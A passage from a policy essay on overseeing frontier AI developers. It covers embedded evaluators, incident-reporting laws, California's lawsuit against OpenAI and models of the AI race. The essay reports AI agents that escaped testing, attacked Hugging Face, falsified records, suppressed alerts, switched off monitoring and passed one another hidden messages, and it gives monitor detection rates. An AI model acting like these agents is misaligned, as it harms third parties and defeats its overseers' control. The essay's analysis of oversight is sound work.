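Transluce's agreement has a narrower problem. If its staff discover that an internal model deceives its testers, they can tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, but they can't tell the public unless they find the same behavior in a released model. Yet a large part of the reason for putting evaluators inside the company is to check models that are never released.

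Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, or to a government body if that fails. The developer should then publish which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out. This would be especially useful for faults that a company knows about but has neglected. For example, an evaluator who noticed the alarms before the Hugging Face attack would have needed to quickly bypass the leaders who misunderstood them.

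### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them?

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* and KSL. Goodfire, by contrast, could one day sell itself to a company it examines, which gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with that company. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests some independence.

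Economists have tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the businesses they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try something different, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected 233 of 473 factories and changed the rules for them over two years:

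- Each factory got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

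The economists introduced most of these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, removes only one source of pressure. OpenAI still selected all four assessors and can decide whether to invite them back. METR felt this kind of pressure when it edited its report on Hugging Face.

Under an arrangement closer to the one in Gujarat, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. Few evaluators are available at present. Apollo's team of six is large compared with the one or two people METR sent in March and in the summer. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply over time.

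Repeating the measurements would be harder with AI. A technician can test the smoke from the same chimney twice, but no instrument measures how honest a model is. The nearest equivalent might be to plant faults, as in the proposed tests of companies' own checks, and count how many the evaluators find.

The terms have improved, though. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model in 2025, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and received guidelines from OpenAI on which recommendations were in scope (METR, 2025). A year later, METR could publicly contradict Anthropic's risk report.

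### Trade secrets

Evaluators who work inside a company will learn things that its rivals would like to know, sometimes by accident, and many of these evaluators also work with those rivals. This is a serious objection to giving them access, and developers can't be expected to ignore it.

AI companies could copy some of the ways other industries reduce this danger. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators use the company's own computers, work in separate rooms, and agree not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strict enough rules, evaluators might be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Showing evaluators sensitive material on the premises can also be safer than giving them access over the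 internet.

These precautions protect what evaluators see, but don't settle what they should publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the company's heavy redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse.

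He may well be right about the roadmap. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and readers can't tell which reason explains which redaction. METR could at least publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. The argument for secrecy therefore counts much more against publishing everything than against letting evaluators in.

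Companies may also fear that courts will make them hand over evaluators' reports. In the United States, a federal judge made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments remain voluntary, a company can refuse evaluators to avoid creating records that could later be used against it.

### Cost, weak tests and false reassurance

Embedded assessments take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. For a frontier developer, this is a small burden compared with a serious accident. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face attack caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Evaluators have less staff time to spare, and an organisation that sends its best people to one company for four months can't use them to study anything else during that time.

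A better objection is that the tests are immature. METR found that monitoring software caught 80 percent of bad behavior on average when it could read an agent's reasoning and 52 percent when it couldn't. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt wrote after the Hugging Face investigation that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together.

Evaluators can cause accidents too. OpenAI has disclosed that Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, misconfigured a test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, which let models get online. ITPro also attributes incidents at Meta and Anthropic to Irregular's misconfigurations. If several companies rely on the same small evaluator, its mistakes can affect them all.

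This is a reason to be careful with evaluators' conclusions, but not a good reason to keep evaluators out, because they are unlikely to improve their methods much without access to real systems. A company can truthfully announce that independent experts have examined its models, and many people will hear that without learning which questions the experts were allowed to ask.

How much a clean report should reassure us depends on how likely the evaluators were to find a fault if there was one. Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance that a company's agents have a serious hidden fault, and the evaluators then report that they found nothing. If they had an 80 percent chance of finding such a fault, the probability that it exists falls to:

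(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8 percent

If the evaluators had a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, because they had only six weeks and a short list of permitted questions, the probability that it exists is still about 28 percent. The two reports might be worded identically. Evaluators who want to inform the public should therefore estimate how many faults of each kind they would have missed.

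## What do laws, regulators and courts add?

If a company refuses an evaluator's request for records, the evaluator can do little more than publish the refusal. A regulator or a court can overrule it. Public authority has several powers that reporters, researchers and invited evaluators lack:

- It can set a deadline for disclosure, however embarrassing the news is.
- It can punish a company for lying about its safety practices.
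- It can order a company to change how it works, or to take a model off the market.
- It can demand internal documents in a lawsuit and question staff under oath.

Minnesota's 1994 lawsuit against the large tobacco companies had forced them to disclose around 35 million pages of internal records by the time it was settled in 1998. Researchers still study these records to learn what the companies knew about smoking. No reporter could have obtained more than a fraction of them. But the case took four years, and a frontier AI developer may replace its best model many times in that period. Judges can also let a company keep documents secret from everyone except the other side in the case.

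### The rules so far

California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It is milder than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which SB 53 tries to put into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with disclosure and using the information disclosed to design later rules.

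New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under it. In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

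In the table, "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers active in New York; most duties apply only to those with high revenue | Makers of general-purpose models; strictest duties usually start above 10²⁵ operations | Developers that spend heavily on AI research, with duties that grow with size |
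| Main disclosures | To the public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. To the state: summaries of risks from internal use | To the public: a safety framework. To the state: a statement of identity and ownership | To the EU's AI Office: a safety framework and a report on each model | Model cards, risk-management frameworks and ongoing risk assessments |
| Incident reports | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | "Timely" reports of serious incidents |
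| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | The code expects outside evaluation, with exceptions | Required |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None unless Congress passes it |

The EU can impose much larger penalties than California or New York. For a company with yearly revenue of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, while a single fine of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue. California and New York can fine a company for each violation, but it would take a great many violations to reach the EU's maximum.

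The Commission, which enforces the EU rules, can also demand documents, test a model itself and restrict or recall it. Losing the European market would worry a frontier developer more than most of the smaller American penalties.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor. But nobody could take a signatory to court under the accord for dismissing its auditor.

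### Making companies keep their promises

California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses honest and reasonable mistakes. A watchdog who finds that a company's conduct doesn't match its framework can therefore report it to the state.

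But the law also encourages the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised in companies' frameworks, because the state can't fine a company for breaking a promise it never clearly made.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The allegation may have been wrong, but outsiders could make it within weeks of the law taking effect because the framework was public, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of its own document.

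### Would these laws have caught the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August and emailed the Australian agency 30 days later. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 14 August, and a 15-day rule by 26 August. Either deadline would have been an improvement, at least on paper.

However, California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and New York's runs from when the company determines that one has occurred. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. The report would also have gone to an office in an American state, and that office would have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

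Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach or at Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such deception and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents that falsified records meet this definition, so California's most important reporting rule may not have applied to the best-known AI incident of the year.

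The EU rules have a different gap, because they mostly concern models that a company puts on the market and exempt much of the research and testing that comes before. OpenAI has said it never intended to release the prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face attack.

Legislators, like engineers, can fail to foresee what form a danger will take. Those who wrote these laws knew that developers might lose control of a model, but they pictured an injury or a catastrophe. Instead, hundreds of agents quietly broke into other people's servers.

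### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on two general laws that are much older than frontier AI. He did not claim a breach of SB 53, although the state could have sought far larger fines per violation under it. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may be one reason he did not use it.

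The first claim rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but had removed safeguards from those models and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring its safety framework called for.

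The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with a right shared by a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing could hurt so many people and organisations online that its benefits to society don't justify it. Nuisance law began with problems such as blocked roads and foul water, and American courts disagree about how broadly it applies. California courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. A judge might hesitate to apply it to an experiment that went wrong on a computer network.

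The allegation that attracted the most attention is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public.

IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks. Some may have been as trivial as an agent visiting a website it should not have reached. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which blurs this distinction. Readers can't judge the gap between 27 and 80 until they know how serious the undisclosed cases were.

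The two sides are fighting over that information. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, as part of the investigation described in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If the allegations are true, even a formal demand from the state's chief law officer had not produced the records within seven weeks. A judge can now order OpenAI to produce them and penalise it if it doesn't.

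The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" but also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Both statements can be true, because courts in accident cases usually ask whether the defendant should have expected that general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A builder who leaves a trench uncovered can be liable without knowing who will fall in. A court can likewise hold a developer responsible for a fault whose form nobody foresaw, if the type of danger was known and an ordinary precaution would have helped.

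California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the practices, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI spends more than that in a day on searching its own records. But courts can count violations differently, for example by counting each misleading statement to a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but there were about 240,000 violations. Even so, the order to change OpenAI's testing could be the most valuable part of a victory. The court would then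 need an expert to check that OpenAI was obeying it.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

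The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out is partly fair, since agents from Anthropic and other developers have also caused incidents. But it is no defense against the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. If the problem is common across the industry, California may have reason to investigate other companies too, but not to drop this case.

No court has ruled on any of these allegations. In late November, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter.

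On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been what prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley, who had investigated Meta's chatbots the year before, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. Congress can call witnesses and publish what it learns, but a Senate inquiry can't fine a company or order it to change.

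### Writing rules for faults nobody has predicted

The simplest safety rule requires a specific precaution, such as a particular filter on internet access. This works for a known fault, and compliance is easy to check. But the rule doesn't help with other faults, and it may become outdated before the legislature meets again.

A legislature can forbid an outcome without knowing how it might come about. For example, it can prohibit a company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. The company then has to work out how they might do it, and it knows more about its systems than any official. But such a rule takes effect mainly after the harm, and it deters a company only as much as the company fears getting caught. It also doesn't help with damage too large for any company to pay for.

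The law can also regulate a company's process by requiring it to look for new faults, record what its agents do, investigate alarms, and name someone with the authority to stop a test. Process rules suit unforeseen risks well because an inspector can check compliance before anything goes wrong. For example, an inspector in June 2026 could have asked OpenAI who decided whether to stop an evaluation after an alarm, without foreseeing that agents would attack Hugging Face. The danger is that a company meets the requirements on paper without changing how it works.

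Each kind of rule makes up for some of the weaknesses of the others, so a sensible law would combine them. SB 53 relies heavily on process rules. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Rules also have to change as people learn. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public institutions using AI review their controls every three or six months and study near misses as well as incidents. He also wants them to agree in advance which AI abilities or patterns of incidents will automatically trigger stricter controls or a suspension, so that officials don't spend weeks arguing about what to do. His proposal synthesizes other people's reports, and nobody has tested it.

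American states revise their rules more slowly. Each year, SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks and a state department to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions. New York went further and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office may be able to correct some mistakes without waiting for the legislature, and it will be able to draw on what happened in 2026 when it starts work.

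### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early in bad weather and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report near misses. Many distrusted the offer, since the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over the collection of reports. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA agreed to waive penalties for people who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. Pilots, air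 traffic controllers and others have since sent more than two million reports.

Denmark's experience is better evidence that the protection mattered. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own errors, and they filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory but confidential, and promised not to punish those who reported. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year. Controllers had been keeping quiet about most of their mistakes. Since Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, we can't tell how much each contributed, but a duty alone would have been easy to evade when only the controller knew about the error.

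AI needs something like this because near misses reveal a fault while it is still easy to fix. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another unauthorised messages two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If other developers had heard about the messages in May, they could have checked their own training runs for the same behaviour. None of the laws in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell them.

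The comparison with aviation has limits. The FAA's promise protects individuals, and an airline that skimps on maintenance can't escape punishment by reporting it. A pilot also has a personal reason to want safer flights, while an AI company may lose customers by admitting a near miss. A similar scheme for AI should therefore protect engineers generously and companies only narrowly. For example, the state could reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports an incident it found itself, but still make it pay for any damage, and fully punish companies that hide incidents.

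The body that collects incident reports shouldn't be the one that prosecutes. California's SB 53 takes a step in this direction by having the state's emergency office receive the reports and the attorney general enforce the law. It also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, but it doesn't promise companies leniency for reporting.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandated disclosure nearly always fails. They studied the forms that American law makes businesses and professionals give to ordinary people, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. For disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right facts, businesses and professionals must explain them clearly, and people must read them, understand them and use them to make a better decision. A single form may be too long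 to understand, and even if every form were short, nobody would have time to read all of them. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure rules because they cost the government little and offend few people. A disclosure rule can also do harm by taking the place of a rule that would have solved the problem.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to frontier AI, because the intended readers are different. A safety framework can be useful even if only twenty people read it, as long as they are experts, reporters or officials who know what to look for. Luca Righetti, for example, found the weakness in OpenAI's biological tests by reading a document that most ChatGPT customers have never opened.

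The last point is harder to answer. California adopted a disclosure law after its governor had vetoed a stronger one, and legislators who have passed a transparency law may feel they have dealt with the subject. Brookings' account of the strategy assumes that they will return to the subject and use the evidence. The incidents of 2026 have given them plenty of evidence to use. If California still has the same definition of an incident in two years, that will suggest that Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right.

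Disclosure also seems to work better when an official has to read it and act on it than when a company only posts it on its website. New York will require large developers to file statements with an office that has staff, rulemaking power and funding from the developers, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

### Does liability punish companies for looking?

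A company that searches hard for incidents will find more of them, and a prosecutor can then use them against it. This is already happening to OpenAI, which itself supplied the figure of 80 incidents. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents used internally were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a research report in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents, or at least not to record them.

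Suppose that the fine for an incident is $10 million and there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders will discover it if the company says nothing. The expected cost is:

- if the company reports the incident: $10 million;
- if it stays silent: 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million.

A company that cares only about fines will stay silent. If the state cuts the fine to $1 million for incidents that a company promptly reports, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent. The state could also raise the fine for concealment above $50 million, which would have the same effect without reducing the fine for companies that report.

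American environmental regulators have for decades been more lenient with companies that report their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and repairs the damage. The company still gives up any significant profit it made by breaking the rules.

A discount for reporting incidents doesn't address companies that choose not to look for them. The law also needs to require developers to search, and to hold them responsible for incidents that a reasonable search would have found. This would have helped with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its records.

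Fear of liability can also make a company more careful, and the public has little reason to give that up. Without liability, OpenAI would have faced only its own cleanup costs and some bad publicity for the risks it imposed on Hugging Face. The objection supports treating honest companies better than dishonest ones, but it does little to justify immunity.

### Capture by the industry

Regulators can come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, since a company has far more at stake in a rule than any single voter does. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry, or depend on it for expertise. The FAA, despite its success with reporting, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019,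 killing 346 people.

The history of New York's RAISE Act gives some support to this worry. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied, Ha (2025) writes in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also applied the heaviest duties to fewer companies by replacing a test based on computing power with one based on revenue. A well-funded company with a powerful model but few customers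 could now escape those duties.

Lobbying isn't always regulatory capture. A revenue test spares small companies costs they can hardly afford, and the final law still has the shorter deadline New York's legislators wanted. But it is hard to think of a safety reason for cutting the fines by 90 percent.

California has even more reason to be lenient with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's decision to sue OpenAI anyway counts against the claim that capture is inevitable, though one lawsuit doesn't prove that a state is independent.

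The best protection against capture is to avoid relying on one regulator. An industry would find it much harder to win over an elected attorney general, a financial regulator in another state, the European Commission and a panel of judges than a single federal agency. Whistleblowers and reporters also make capture harder to hide. The same reasoning favours having many independent critics, and it has the same weakness here, since officials who all get their technical advice from the companies will tend to make the same mistakes.

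### Federal override of state law

The variety of regulators may not last. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order intended to override state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband funding. The president can't repeal a state law by himself, so the order works only if judges agree with the Justice Department or states give in. New York didn't give in, and completed its law the following March.

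Congress has the power to replace state laws, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards so that companies don't face conflicting state rules. This is reasonable, because a developer that has an incident shouldn't need lawyers to work out which states require which forms and by when, especially during an emergency. Illinois has also taken up the subject, in SB 315, and other states may follow.

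The patchwork of state laws is still small, though. New York rewrote its law partly to match California's. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that New York's new office can accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own, and SB 53 gives California a similar option. Companies could therefore report incidents under a single federal system without Congress abolishing the rest of either state's law.

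A national law could also be stricter than the state laws it replaced. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, which neither California nor New York does. Its supporters come from both parties and include Lori Trahan, one of the Democrats who questioned Altman about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers. If the bill passed as written, the public would probably gain more from the audits than it would lose from the end of two similar disclosure laws.

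If Congress sets one standard for AI and forbids the states to exceed it, the greater loss would come later. Nobody knows yet which definitions, deadlines and penalties work best, and states that try different ones can learn from each other's mistakes. Under a single standard, everyone would depend on Congress to notice when it becomes outdated. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum and letting states add to it, as it has done for much pollution from factories and power plants.

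The wording of a federal statute would also affect cases like Bonta's. His suit rests on general laws against deception and nuisance that apply to any business. A statute that replaced only state rules written for frontier AI would probably still allow such suits. One that blocked any state action over the safety of AI models could end them, including suits over faults that Congress had never considered.

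## Does openness make rivals race harder?

A disclosure law that treats every developer alike can still do harm if it makes them hurry. A company that sees that its rivals are close behind may skip safety work it would otherwise have done. If so, secrecy protects the public as well as the company's profits.

### Why a lead buys safety

Bostrom argues that when developers publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as they go, more of them stay near the front because everyone can use what is published. He imagines a leading team that has finished a very advanced system but needs another six months to build and test the controls. If the team is eight months ahead, it can do this work and still be first. If openness has cut its lead to three months, a rival will pass it halfway through the work.

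Some precautions reduce a system's performance rather than delay its development. In one of Bostrom's examples, the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A team could accept that slowdown for a while if it had a long lead, but not in a close race.

A larger field is also more likely to include a reckless competitor. If each competitor has a 10 percent chance of being willing to proceed without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27 percent among three competitors and 65 percent among ten.

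Bostrom thinks openness does little harm while advanced AI is far off, because the knowledge would spread anyway before it mattered. A company could therefore publish now and stop later. But a company that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't promised to share the benefits of AI, and that promise is one of the main reasons to favor openness. Bostrom wrote this in 2017. Now that developers use AI for much of their own research, it is harder to say that advanced AI is far off.

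### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry into a mathematical game. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s depends only on that team's precautions.

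A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can expect:

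- s(1 − e) if it stays behind;
- slightly less than s − Δ if it cuts its own safety just enough to win.

The rival will stay behind as long as the leader's safety level, s, is no greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

For example, if e is 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

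The leader with the small lead can't make the race safer just by being more careful. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team would expect a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind but almost 0.5 from cutting its own safety to just under 0.5 and winning. The winner would then be less safe than the leader had wanted to be.

### Can knowing more be dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. They may know nobody's capability, not even their own. They may know only their own, or they may know everyone's. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

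| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 19% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 42% |

A higher μ means skill matters more relative to risk-taking. Ignorance is always safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even a very strong team will cut corners if another strong team is close behind.

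Bostrom concludes that publishing what AI systems can do could worsen a race even if the information helped no one build AI. This challenges Kokotajlo's compromise, which is to publish what the latest systems can do but keep the weights secret.

However, most of the added danger in the table comes from teams learning how capable they are themselves, and disclosure rules don't control that. Once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals adds fewer than 10 percentage points to the danger in two of the examples and subtracts about 14 in the other.

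The result also depends on some strong assumptions:

- The first advanced AI settles the matter, so coming second is worth only what the winner's success is worth to the loser.
- Every precaution costs speed.
- Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond if a rival slows down.
- No critic finds a fault, and no customer, employee or regulator punishes carelessness.

Because of the last assumption, the model includes a downside of openness but none of the benefits of scrutiny, so we can't use it to judge which is larger.

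### When rivals can respond to each other

Several economists have since studied more detailed models of the race. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, for instance, examined how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster comes from pushing the frontier forward. Once that risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately what the other is doing, a firm that stops knows its rival will follow, so neither goes beyond a certain point. If that information arrives slowly, a firm that stops may see its rival pull ahead for a long time. Both may then keep going forever, which makes disaster certain.

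Faster news doesn't always help, though. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might be irrational and never stop. If trust is very low, they race to disaster however good their information is. If trust is moderate, slightly faster news can tempt each firm to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes sensible again only when the news is fast enough. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none.

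*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and later resume. It finds that a pause is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats has time to build a larger lead. If Kokotajlo's guess about the usual delay before release is right, a company that kept to the pause might be as much as nine months behind before it learned that its rival had cheated.

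*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's. It models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A racing company gets the whole benefit of its speed but considers only a third of the extra danger, because the other two companies bear the rest.

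Gan then supposes that every company publishes its capability findings at once. None of them can get ahead, so there is no prize for hurrying. A company's research now speeds everyone up a little and adds to the shared danger in the same proportion, so the company has to weigh that danger in full. As a result, the companies slow down to the pace they would have chosen together:

| | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
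|---|---|---|
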